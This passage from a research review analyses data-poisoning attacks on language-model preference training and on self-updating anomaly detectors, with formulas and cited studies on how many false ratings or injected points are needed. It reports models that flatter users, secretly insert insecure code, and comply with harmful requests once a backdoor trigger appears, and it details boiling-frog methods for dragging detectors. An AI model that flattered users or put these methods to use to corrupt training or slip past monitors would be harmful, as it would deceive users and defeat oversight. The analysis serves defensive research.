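The minimum may not be achievable, because the attacker can reverse only comparisons that already exist, and their feature differences have to add up to the right direction. Finding the smallest suitable set is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues planted an attack of seven reversals in a sample of 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and both of their methods found all seven. Retraining on the altered data moved the model about 0.224 from the clean version on their measure of distance, while the models trained on recovered attacks ended up about 0.012 from the intended target. The test shows that the gradient calculation can identify damaging labels, but the researchers knew the features and had made sure that a small attack existed.

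In a neural network, the features change during training, so the shift is no longer constant. It still has an exact formula, with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities in place of Δψ, but an attacker can calculate it only for a particular version of the model. For a reward model whose scores are linear in fixed features, the shift is constant again, though the altered scores affect the language model only through reinforcement learning. The discount multiplies the shift in the same way in each case.

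### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that all 100 honest comparisons in each step concern the attacked question, but in a real dataset most would concern something else. If only one per step is relevant, the honest weight on that question at γ = 0.95 is 20, and A's lead is 8. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a burst of about eight false ones could then reverse that lead. With equal weights, it would take about 400. An attacker's share of the whole dataset is therefore a poor measure of the danger on a rarely discussed topic.

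A recency-weighted score can also rest on little evidence without showing it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) argues that a reputation system should report confidence separately from the recency-weighted score. One of its formulas sets uncertainty at 2/(n + 2), where n is the discounted amount of evidence. For the topic with one comparison per step, uncertainty falls to 0.2 per cent after 1,000 equally weighted steps. At γ = 0.95, it stays above 9 per cent however long the history.

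Real models also generalise from one prompt to another, so honest votes on related questions may support A even when few people have voted on the attacked question. But false votes can also affect answers to other prompts. Hillel and colleagues designed their attack so that feedback on artificial coin-flip prompts would change answers to ordinary questions. They also cite evidence that the number of malicious examples can matter more than their share. If so, a low weighted share would offer less protection than the 2/7 threshold suggests.

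The reference model can make the attack harder. In DPO, reversing the majority makes training push the model from its reference towards B, but the model may still prefer A if the reference strongly did. Suppose the reference favours A by nine to one. With β at 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used for their language models, an attacker using a burst at γ = 0.95 needs about 1,140 false comparisons to make B the more likely answer, instead of 800. With β at 1, the attacker needs about 12,000. Similarly, Nika and colleagues find that when the attacker supplies all the data in log-linear DPO, the number of comparisons required grows roughly with the square of the distance between the reference and the target.

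Developers may also filter feedback before training. A filter that removes half the false comparisons and no honest ones doubles the number that attackers must submit. But recency weighting can interfere with some filters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, which removes the K comparisons whose reversal would shift the gradient most, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. If a developer included the recency discount when calculating those shifts, the filter would tend to remove the newest comparisons, which recency weighting is meant to emphasize.

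Finally, the weighting may matter less if the model is flexible enough to fit conflicting votes together. In the time-series experiments in *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)*, a forgetting factor of 0.9 made almost no difference to prediction errors once the model had many more parameters than observations, because it could fit old and new observations together. A language model could do something similar if the conflicting votes came from differently worded prompts. The weighting must still have some effect, because discounting clearly changed which preferences Llama 2 learned in Son and colleagues' tests, but the attacker's real advantage could be smaller than the factor of 50 in the example.

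## What happens when attackers target detectors that keep learning?

Attackers can retrain a self-updating detector until it treats an attack as normal, and discarding old data makes this easier. But if honest data keeps arriving, they can move the detector only up to a limit that depends on their share of the data, however long the attack lasts.

Intrusion detectors have much the same problem as preference training. Normal network traffic varies with the time of day and the software people run, so a detector trained only once goes out of date. But if it keeps retraining on all incoming traffic, it also trains on what attackers send.

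### Dragging a running average

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses one of the simplest detectors of this kind. The detector represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space and keeps the average of past points, called the centre. If a new point is more than a distance r from the centre, the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, it treats the point as normal and uses it to update the centre.

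The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular attack that lies outside the radius. They know how the detector works and where its centre is, but they can only send new data, not change what the detector has stored. Sending the attack immediately would raise an alarm, so they first send points that lie just inside the radius, on the side nearest the attack. Each point moves the centre slightly towards the attack, so the next point can lie slightly further out. Eventually the attack falls within the radius.

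Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance in radii that the centre has moved towards the attack. They prove that the best point to inject is always one radius from the current centre, on the line towards the attack. How far that point moves the centre depends on the detector's memory.

Suppose first that the detector starts with n points and never forgets any. The first injected point then moves the centre by about 1/n of a radius, but later ones count for less because the average covers more and more points. After i injections, the total is

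D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x over the preceding unit interval. Solving for i gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

Nelson and Joseph first showed this exponential growth in 2006, and it seemed to favor defenders. However, a detector that never discards old data also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic.

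Now fix the memory at n points. Every injected point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many came before it, so D = i/n and the attacker needs only

i = nD

With n = 1,000 and D = 5, unlimited memory requires about 147,000 injected points and the fixed memory 5,000.

The proof for fixed memory uses the update rule

new centre = (1 − 1/n) × old centre + (1/n) × new point

This is exponential discounting with γ = 1 − 1/n and an effective memory of n points, so the result applies to a weighting closely related to the one in NS-DPO. Kloft and Laskov show that the result also holds on average if the detector drops a random old point each time, and they argue that dropping the oldest point, as a sliding window does, is no safer.

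They also tried a cleverer rule, which drops the stored point nearest to the new one. This ought to preserve variety in the memory and so resist a stream of similar injected points. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still advanced at a steady rate. That rate increased with the number of dimensions, and in high-dimensional data this rule was even less secure than the simple one.

### Why the attacker's share sets a limit

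So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from honest users otherwise, and that honest points still average out at the original centre. An attacker's point pushes the centre 1/n of a radius further away. An honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, so the pull gets stronger as the centre moves. The expected change per point is

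[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). If displacement starts at zero, its expected value rises towards that level but does not pass it, however long the attack lasts. The attacker therefore needs a share of at least D/(1 + D) to reach a displacement of D.

| Displacement needed, in radii | Points needed, unlimited memory | Points needed, fixed memory | Minimum share if honest data keeps arriving |
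|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

The middle columns assume n = 1,000 and an attacker who supplies every new point. The last column doesn't depend on n, because the length of the memory affects only how soon the centre approaches its limit. Kloft and Laskov prove the limit for fixed memory, but the same balance of pushes and pulls applies to unlimited memory. If the attacker supplies 15 per cent of new points and n = 1,000, the centre covers nine tenths of the distance to its limit after about 2,700 new points with fixed memory and about 14,000 with unlimited memory.

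There is a gap in this argument. As the centre moves, some honest points end up outside the radius, where they raise false alarms. If the detector also excludes them from training, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a set level α, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. With this safeguard, the expected displacement is at most

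[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For an attacker with a 15 per cent share and an α of 0.5 per cent, the limit rises only from 0.176 to 0.182 radii. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, and only then training on it. This slows adaptation, and a detector that has stopped updating can't follow real changes either.

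### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types. They generated the attacks with a standard penetration-testing tool. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and they set its radius to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all the new data. The detector stored 250 requests and used the nearest-point rule. The attacker never had to replace more than 35 per cent of the stored requests to get an attack accepted, and some attacks needed no preparation.

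They then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. It ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent, depending on the type of attack. To check the formula, they simulated an attack that should require 15.2 per cent. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 per cent.

The required shares were low because the attacks were hard to tell from normal requests. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and at that distance the exponential protection of unlimited memory makes almost no difference, as the first row of the table shows. The choice between remembering and forgetting matters much more when the attacker has to move the boundary a long way. Kloft and Laskov point out that reaching even a modest share could be hard on a very busy site but might take little effort on a quiet one.

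### Boiling the frog

An attacker may also spread the preparation over several rounds of retraining. Researchers named this the boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested such an attack on a detector that monitors a whole network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data varies most. Normal traffic on a network's links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions describe most of it. Traffic that doesn't fit them raises an alarm. Before a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with data, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, along the planned route. The detector then learns to treat large swings on that route as normal.

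The data were traffic measurements taken every five minutes on Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. On clean data the detector missed 4 per cent of attacks. In the one-week version, the attacker added chaff throughout the week before the attack. An average traffic increase of 4 per cent on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and an increase of 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. Adding most of the chaff when the links were already busy worked better than adding it in random bursts, but required knowledge of the traffic at the compromised site.

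In the boiling-frog version, the attacker increased the volume by 5 per cent each week. After three weeks, the attack had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. The group's follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), concluded that the slow approach greatly reduces the amount of chaff and only moderately lengthens the preparation. The detector adds each week's poisoned traffic to the baseline it uses to judge the next week's, so an increase that would have looked odd at the start no longer does.

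Giving PCA more directions did not help. As a defence, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaces ordinary PCA with a version less sensitive to extreme values. Filters that only reject sudden outliers are a weaker defence. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) defeated such filters in a different kind of system, where computers estimate the delays between them by assigning each other positions on a map. The attack moved false positions in steps too small for the filters to reject.

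### A detector that seemed to resist

Principal component analysis (PCA) is unusually sensitive to contaminated data. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (2018), by Madani and Vlajic, found that an autoencoder was less affected. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm.

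In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) gave this kind of detector a harder test. They used data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore and chose ten recorded attacks in which someone had falsified a sensor reading, for instance making a full tank look empty so that it would overflow. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights and its retraining schedule. The detector retrained only on data that had not raised an alarm, so the attacker had to feed it a series of false readings, each accepted as normal and each closer to the planned attack. The finished model also had to raise no alarms on clean data.

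The attacker failed to hide any of the ten attacks at full size. When the researchers shrank them, four got through, with at most two poisoned sequences each. One of those four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold. Kravchik and Shabtai then stopped all four with simple changes. For three, they had the detector monitor two more related sensors, and for the other, they halved the alarm threshold. They attribute the detector's strength partly to the physical constraints among water level, flow and valve positions, which make a false reading from one sensor conflict with the others.

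Ten months later, the same two researchers and a third reported much less reassuring results in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020). They tested seven of the ten attacks on a similar detector. When the detector examined only two consecutive readings at a time, the attacker hid all seven, using between 1 and 11 poisoned sequences. When it examined 30, the attacker hid six, using between 5 and 39. The longer window reduced the detector's overall accuracy score by only 2 to 4 per cent. Lower alarm thresholds also made poisoning harder and sometimes impossible.

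The two papers tested slightly different things. The later one recreated the attacks by altering stretches of normal data, because the recordings didn't include the sensors' true values during the attacks. It also limited the changes to the width of a sensor's normal range, whereas some of the original attacks went far beyond it. This probably explains much of the difference in their results. The earlier paper's title is therefore too strong, though both studies found that a stricter detector that considers more evidence at once is harder to poison.

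Those experiments used recorded data, which can't react to an attacker. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated chemical plant whose controllers respond to false readings. This made the attacker's job harder, because the poison could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. With these models, all four attacks they designed succeeded, after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences.

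The attacker's knowledge of the detector's design mattered a great deal. In separate tests on artificial signals, the researchers prepared poison for an autoencoder and used it against a different type of neural network. The poison failed in all 70 tests. It reduced the second network's error on the planned attack by a similar amount, but the error was still high enough to trigger an alarm. An attacker who has to guess the detector's design may therefore make some progress but still get caught.

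### False reports to Gmail

Developers of malware and spam filters can't inspect most of their training data by hand, and some of it comes from their opponents. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) notes that security companies gather malware samples from public repositories and decoy computers, so an attacker can supply samples by leaving them there. Poisoning can also make a filter block legitimate mail. In a 2008 attack summarised in lecture slides from Northeastern University, spammers send emails full of dictionary words so that the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. The problem has outlasted these early filters. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) examines poisoned retraining in intrusion detectors, though the attacker in that study plants a hidden trigger.

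The case closest to preference poisoning comes from Gmail, whose users can report messages that the spam filter has misjudged. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey by an anti-abuse researcher at Google, describes advanced groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to try to shift the filter's learned boundary between good and bad mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

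This is evidence that organised groups will attack a feedback channel when they stand to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about how well such attacks work, because Bursztein doesn't give the number of accounts involved or the effect on the filter. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so corrupting one component wouldn't necessarily have let the spam through.

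Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group can contribute to training and warns against giving too much weight to errors that users report. He also advises developers to run each new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic before releasing it, and to require it to correctly classify a curated set of known good and bad messages, which works as an anchor set.

Some attackers have motives other than profit. According to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the CNN app's ranking in app stores. They wanted only to change how a system judged something, not to hide a malicious file, so they resemble a group trying to change a model's values more closely than the spammers do.

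### How far does the comparison with preference training go?

The limit on the attacker's share carries over almost exactly to preference votes. If a vote for response A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and 70 per cent of honest votes favour A, the honest average is 0.4. Attackers who want to reverse the majority must lower the average to 0. Putting D = 0.4 into D/(1 + D) gives 2/7, the threshold calculated earlier for preference votes. The results match because, when the average reaches 0, a vote for B lies one unit beyond it, just as an injected point lies one radius beyond the detector's centre, and in both cases honest data pulls the average back.

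The exponential protection carries over less well to preference training. It arises because the detector rejects anything outside its radius, which forces the attacker to advance in small steps while the memory grows. Preference training normally has no such rule, so a rater's vote for B counts on the first day, however strongly the model favours A. A group therefore doesn't need to shift its votes gradually unless the developer screens for sudden changes.

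The number of false comparisons needed to shift preference scores also grows exponentially with the target score gap, since that gap is the logarithm of a ratio of votes. In the earlier example with γ = 0.95, a burst of about 800 false comparisons brings B level with A, but giving B a lead of 2 in score takes about 9,700. With 1,000 equally weighted steps, both figures are about 50 times higher. Forgetting therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed by the same factor however far the group wants to shift the scores. When the target is the detector, forgetting barely reduces the effort needed to move it a short distance, but the reduction becomes enormous over long distances.

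Lacking a radius harms preference training less than it would harm a detector. Without a radius, a single extreme point could move a detector's average as far as the attacker liked, but in preference training no comparison counts for more than one vote.

A system that trains on its own responses may still have something like a radius, since ordinary users can reward only what the model produces. If the model never gives the answer they want, they have to reward the closest one it does give, wait for an update, and then reward something closer. Each round would widen the range of answers available in the next, much as each injected point lets the next lie further out. In a fast loop such as Cursor's, the rounds could follow one another within hours. This is a conjecture based on the structure of the two systems, and none of the detector studies tests it.

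The attackers' aims differ too. Someone attacking a detector needs it to miss one particular item, perhaps only once, and wants everything else to look normal. A group trying to change a model's values needs the change to appear across many prompts, which is harder to do and to conceal. But the group needs much less technical knowledge. The attackers in the autoencoder studies had to calculate their false readings from the detector's weights, while a rater only has to choose one response over another.

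Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm safeguard has no obvious counterpart in preference training. An operator can tell that a detector has gone wrong when it flags traffic known to be harmless, and Google can check whether a reported email is spam. If a model starts to favour convenience over privacy, no similar fact shows that it has made a mistake. Users may complain, but some would also complain about a legitimate change.

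The limit ν/(1 − ν) also assumes that honest data stays where it was, but developers adopt recency weighting because they expect preferences to change. If the honest average drifts in the attacker's direction, the limit increases by the full amount of the drift. In the web-traffic example, an honest drift of 0.1 radii towards the attack would cut the share the attacker needs from about 15 per cent to about 7 per cent. A group that pushes in the direction opinion is already moving would therefore need fewer votes, and a developer would find it harder to separate the group's influence from the natural change.

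## How far can poisoned preferences move a language model?

A few hundred false ratings can change how a small language model answers on a narrow subject, even when the attackers can only write prompts and rate the replies. Researchers haven't shown that such ratings can shift a model's values across many unrelated situations. None of the experiments below attacks a recency-weighted scheme, so we can check the advantage calculated earlier only indirectly, by looking at how much old honest data protects a model.

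### Attackers who control the stored data

The first studies gave the attacker control over stored comparisons, and most planted backdoors. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr altered comparisons so that a secret trigger in the prompt would make harmful answers score well. Altering 0.5 per cent of the data corrupted the reward model, but about 5 per cent had to be altered for the backdoor to survive later reinforcement learning. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), RankPoison flipped labels so that a trigger word made the model write unusually long replies. Best-of-Venom (2024) added comparisons instead of changing existing ones, and made models mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably. PoisonBench (2024) tested a wide range of models and found that small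 amounts of poison had disproportionately large effects.

Some reported attacks altered a very small share of the training data. *SAFER* (2025) cites a backdoor planted through DPO with 0.5 per cent poisoned data, and attacks by Wu and colleagues that flipped 0.3 per cent of the labels.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the stages of training, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker reversed comparisons whose prompts contained a trigger phrase, to make the model comply with harmful requests. On the smallest model, reversing 1.5 per cent of the DPO comparisons made the attack succeed on 92.8 per cent of triggered requests, and reversing 2 per cent made it succeed every time. Reversing 5 per cent of a reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself, and worked on the larger models only if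 the attacker had also poisoned the instruction tuning that came first.

This difference matters for a scheme like Llama 3's, because DPO is the stage that uses the shortest history of preference data, and Sanderson and colleagues found it easier to corrupt. However, Nika and colleagues' theory suggests that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model, because DPO has a stronger tendency to keep the model near that reference. Which stage is more exposed may therefore depend on how large a change the attacker wants.

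### A learned preference may not show in the answers

A model can learn to rank a poisoned answer first and still rarely write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a DPO experiment in which 10 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, rather than a secret phrase, and the model was supposed to respond with a negative view of AI whether or not the user had asked for an opinion.

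Before training, a Pythia model gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5 per cent of the poisoned pairs, and after training it did so in 98.7 per cent. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 1.3 to 99.6 per cent. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30 per cent of the time with Pythia and 7 per cent with Qwen.

The likely reason is that DPO trains on the relative likelihood of two answers and doesn't directly make either one common. Suppose a model would write the poisoned answer once in a million attempts and the rejected one once in ten thousand. Training can reverse their order just by making the rejected answer a thousand times rarer. The poisoned answer is then more likely than the rejected one, but the model still almost always writes something else.

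The same caution applies to the evidence that discounting works. Son and colleagues measured NS-DPO by reward accuracy, so their results show changes in how a model ranks responses it is given, not in what it writes.

### What ordinary users achieved

*LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel and colleagues, studies the attacker closest to the one considered here, a user who can only write prompts and rate responses. A version listed by the ICLR conference in 2026 covers invented facts, false financial news and insecure code.

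The attacker must find prompts for which the model is roughly as likely to give the answer the attacker wants as the normal one, since only an answer that appears some of the time is worth rewarding. In trials, such prompts produced the attacker's answer 43 per cent of the time with GPT-5, 47 per cent with Qwen 2.5 7B and 68 per cent with Zephyr 7B. The researchers didn't train GPT-5, so its figure shows only that users can get a stronger model to produce answers worth rating.

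For the main tests, Zephyr was trained on 2,000 rated responses. The attacker supplied 200, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general preference data. Training mostly used KTO, which learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response.

| Attacker's aim | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in invented entities | 5% | 51–65% | Little or no change |
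| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little or no change |
| Insecure code | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for invented entities came from prompts that also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. When an attacker could write the training examples directly, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open answers. An attacker limited to prompts and ratings therefore lost about a third of the effect in multiple choice and nearly all of it in open answers.

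Some of these results are weak evidence that the model believed the false statements. In the multiple-choice test, the model saw the false statement and had to choose between it and a true one. When asked an open question about the same invented animal, it mostly answered as it would have before. This held for datasets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40 per cent of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, false answers reached 16 per cent.

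By contrast, the insecure-code attack taught the model to switch off a program's check on the identity of the website it connects to, and 60 per cent of the programs the model wrote had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. If so, a value may be easier to shift than a fact, though the study did not test this. A model can already argue for either privacy or convenience, so an attacker needs only to change which one it favours.

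Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly moved in any of these experiments, so a developer who checks only a new model's general abilities would probably miss the change.

The attack was much weaker under DPO than under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. With the same data, the DPO model chose the false statement about 11 per cent of the time in multiple choice and gave it in 5 per cent of open answers. Together with the 7 and 30 per cent from the BenchDoor experiment and the 100 per cent from Sanderson and colleagues, these results show that the percentage of poison predicts little by itself. The behaviour the attacker wants, and whether a clear trigger marks it, seem to matter at least as much.

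### Is it the number of false votes or their share?

In the earlier calculation, an attacker's success depended on the weighted share of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues concluded that it depends mainly on their number. If this holds in general, old honest data offers little protection, and discounting it helps an attacker less than the calculation suggests.

Their evidence comes from the false-news test. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, the model chose the false headline 85 per cent of the time when it also trained on 2,000 clean examples, and 73 per cent with 10,000. The extra clean data cut the poisoned share of the dataset from 33 to 9 per cent, but it cut the attack's effect, measured from the 34 per cent the model chose without any poison, only from 51 points to 39. (The paper's text gives the ratio with 10,000 clean examples as 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings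 and would make dilution look even weaker.)

Simply counting votes would give quite different results. If every clean example had been an honest vote on the same headlines, with 34 per cent favouring the false one as in the model's original choices, the false headline would have received 56 per cent of the vote in the smaller dataset and 40 per cent in the larger one.

But the clean examples were general preference data, not votes on those headlines. Hillel and colleagues describe this data as "largely orthogonal" to the attack, meaning that it pulls the model in unrelated directions. The attacker supplied nearly all the votes on the attacked question in both datasets. The result therefore fits the share formula, if "share" means the share of comparisons that bear on the question.

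Nika and colleagues' mathematics makes the distinction precise. They study a reward model whose scores are linear in fixed features and construct an attack that reaches a chosen target. Take any existing comparison, and let x be the score gap that the target would put between the response the rater chose and the one they rejected. Leaving out a small term that discourages large scores, the existing data's opposition to the target is

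opposition = −Σ x / (1 + e^x)

A vote that the target contradicts has a negative x and adds to the opposition. A vote that agrees with the target has a positive x and reduces it. A comparison on which the target has no bearing has an x of zero and contributes nothing. The largest value that x/(1 + e^x) can take is about 0.278, so that is the most opposition one added comparison can cancel, and the attack needs

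opposition / 0.278

comparisons.

For example, suppose 100 honest raters prefer A to B by 70 to 30, and the attacker wants B to lead by 2 points. The 70 votes for A add about 123 to the opposition and the 30 votes for B remove about 7, leaving 116 for the attacker to cancel. An attacker who can design the ideal pair of responses needs about 417 comparisons. A group that can only vote for B over A needs about 487, because each vote cancels slightly less. Both numbers would be 101 times larger if honest raters cast 10,000 more votes on A and B, split the same way, but adding 10,000 comparisons about cooking would not change them.

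This also explains how Nika and colleagues can prove a bound that grows in proportion to the dataset while experiments find that dataset size hardly matters. The bound must cover the case where all the existing data opposes the attacker, but almost none of the data in the experiments did.

### The evidence from backdoors

The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples comes from outside preference training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as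 the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to make Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a test that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, success passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. A formula that the researchers fitted to those results is

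success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset 100 times larger raises the number needed for 80 per cent success by only about 17 per cent. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same range of data.

But backdoors are an unusually favourable case for the attacker. No honest example contains the trigger, so the attacker supplies everything the model learns about it. In the harmful-request experiments, Souly and colleagues did include honest examples on the same subject, which were refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. But they always used one of these for each poisoned example and increased only the unrelated data. Neither they nor Hillel and colleagues held the number of false examples steady while adding more honest votes on the attacked question, which would show whether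 the number of false examples matters or their share.

### What this means for recency weighting

Discounting should help an attacker most on questions that honest users have often voted on, because it reduces the weight of the old votes that oppose the attacker. With 1,000 steps of history and a γ of 0.95, that weight falls by the factor of 50 calculated earlier. On a subject that nobody else has rated, the attacker's main obstacle is whatever the model learned before preference training, which discounting old comparisons does not affect.

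Most real questions probably lie between these cases. Few users will have rated answers about one particular company, but many may have rated answers that involve honesty, politeness or caution. The number of relevant votes also depends on which prompts the model treats as similar, and a developer can't determine that from a dataset.

Weighting could also help an attacker on a neglected subject. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success with GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 90 to 20. A recency weight multiplies the pull of an individual example in much the same way. NS-DPO doesn't raise the newest comparisons above their ordinary weight, but if a developer raised the learning rate to make up for the weaker pull of the old data, every new false vote would count for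 more. This is an inference, since Souly and colleagues changed the rate for all examples at once.

When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of fine-tuning and kept the learning rate constant, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a successful attack, though 20 were not. When the learning rate declined steadily during the run, as it commonly does, poison at the end was much less effective because the model was barely changing by then. A developer who trains on comparisons in date order with such a schedule would therefore partly cancel the extra weight on recent data, whether that data came from attackers or honest users.

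No published experiment seems to have tested a poisoning attack on recency-weighted preference training. A direct test would need dated comparisons, honest votes on the attacked question, several discount factors and a check of the model's open-ended answers. Son and colleagues applied a discount to dated comparisons without an attacker, and the attack Hillel and colleagues studied used undated data.

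### How coordination changes the cost

The attacks described so far use a fixed dataset. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study a learner that keeps collecting new comparisons during training. An attacker intercepts the answers, leaving them unchanged when the learner does what the attacker wants and otherwise replacing them with answers that make the learner's behaviour look worthless. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that the learner ends up close to the attacker's target and that the number of falsified answers stays within a fixed bound for a given level of accuracy.

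As in the bandit attacks described earlier, the attacker needs to interfere with relatively few trials because the learner gradually stops trying anything else. In a simulated grid where moving right was best, the attack taught the learner to move down instead, and the number of attacked trials grew more slowly than the total. Ordinary users can't intercept answers, and a grid with five moves is much simpler than a language model. Still, the result supports the earlier conjecture that an attack on a system like Cursor's could take less effort once it starts to succeed.

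A group's power also depends on how closely its votes resemble one another. In their 2026 study of label flips, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on what K flips can do in log-linear DPO. If each flip pulls with a strength of at most B, and the similarity between the directions of any two pulls is at most μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the combined pull is at most

B × √(K + μK(K − 1))

An attacker cannot reach a target that requires a stronger pull than this, whichever K labels they choose. 100 flips can pull 100 times as hard as one if their directions are identical, about 46 times as hard if the directions have a similarity of 0.2, and only 10 times as hard if they are unrelated.

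By this reasoning, a group that repeats one demand on similar prompts gains influence almost in proportion to its size, while a group that spreads its votes over unrelated subjects gains much less from each new member. Broad changes would therefore require a larger group than narrow ones. But if a model represents many subjects through a common feature, such as caution, votes on very different prompts could all shift the model in the same direction. The theory takes the features as given, so experiments would have to show whether a real model behaves this way.

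### Do values move, or only habits?

Most preference-poisoning studies aim for a narrow change, and models can confine a backdoor to its trigger quite precisely. In one test, Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model then complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all those without it, and 93 per cent when a similar phrase replaced the trigger. The model learned this boundary from the training data, which included one refusal for every poisoned example. A group that wanted its change to spread would have no reason to supply such refusals.

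The results closest to a change of values are the negative view of AI in the BenchDoor experiment and the favourable or hostile mentions in Best-of-Venom. A user could encounter either without typing a secret phrase. But each concerned a single subject, so neither meets the standard set out earlier for what counts as a value.

In other kinds of training, narrow examples can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant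 that would insert flaws secretly, not just how to write insecure code.

Hillel and colleagues also made a model write insecure code, but they did it with ordinary ratings, whereas Betley and colleagues trained a much larger model on complete examples written for the purpose. After the attack, Hillel and colleagues tested their model's general knowledge but not its attitudes. A feedback attack on code might also alter a model's answers about people or power, but neither study shows this.

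Ratings of individual replies can add up to a broad change in a model's behavior that nobody asked for, though the best evidence comes from a case with no attacker. After OpenAI's April 2025 update, GPT-4o flattered users and endorsed poor ideas on many subjects, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. An attacker with a few hundred false votes would have far less influence than millions of users approving of praise.

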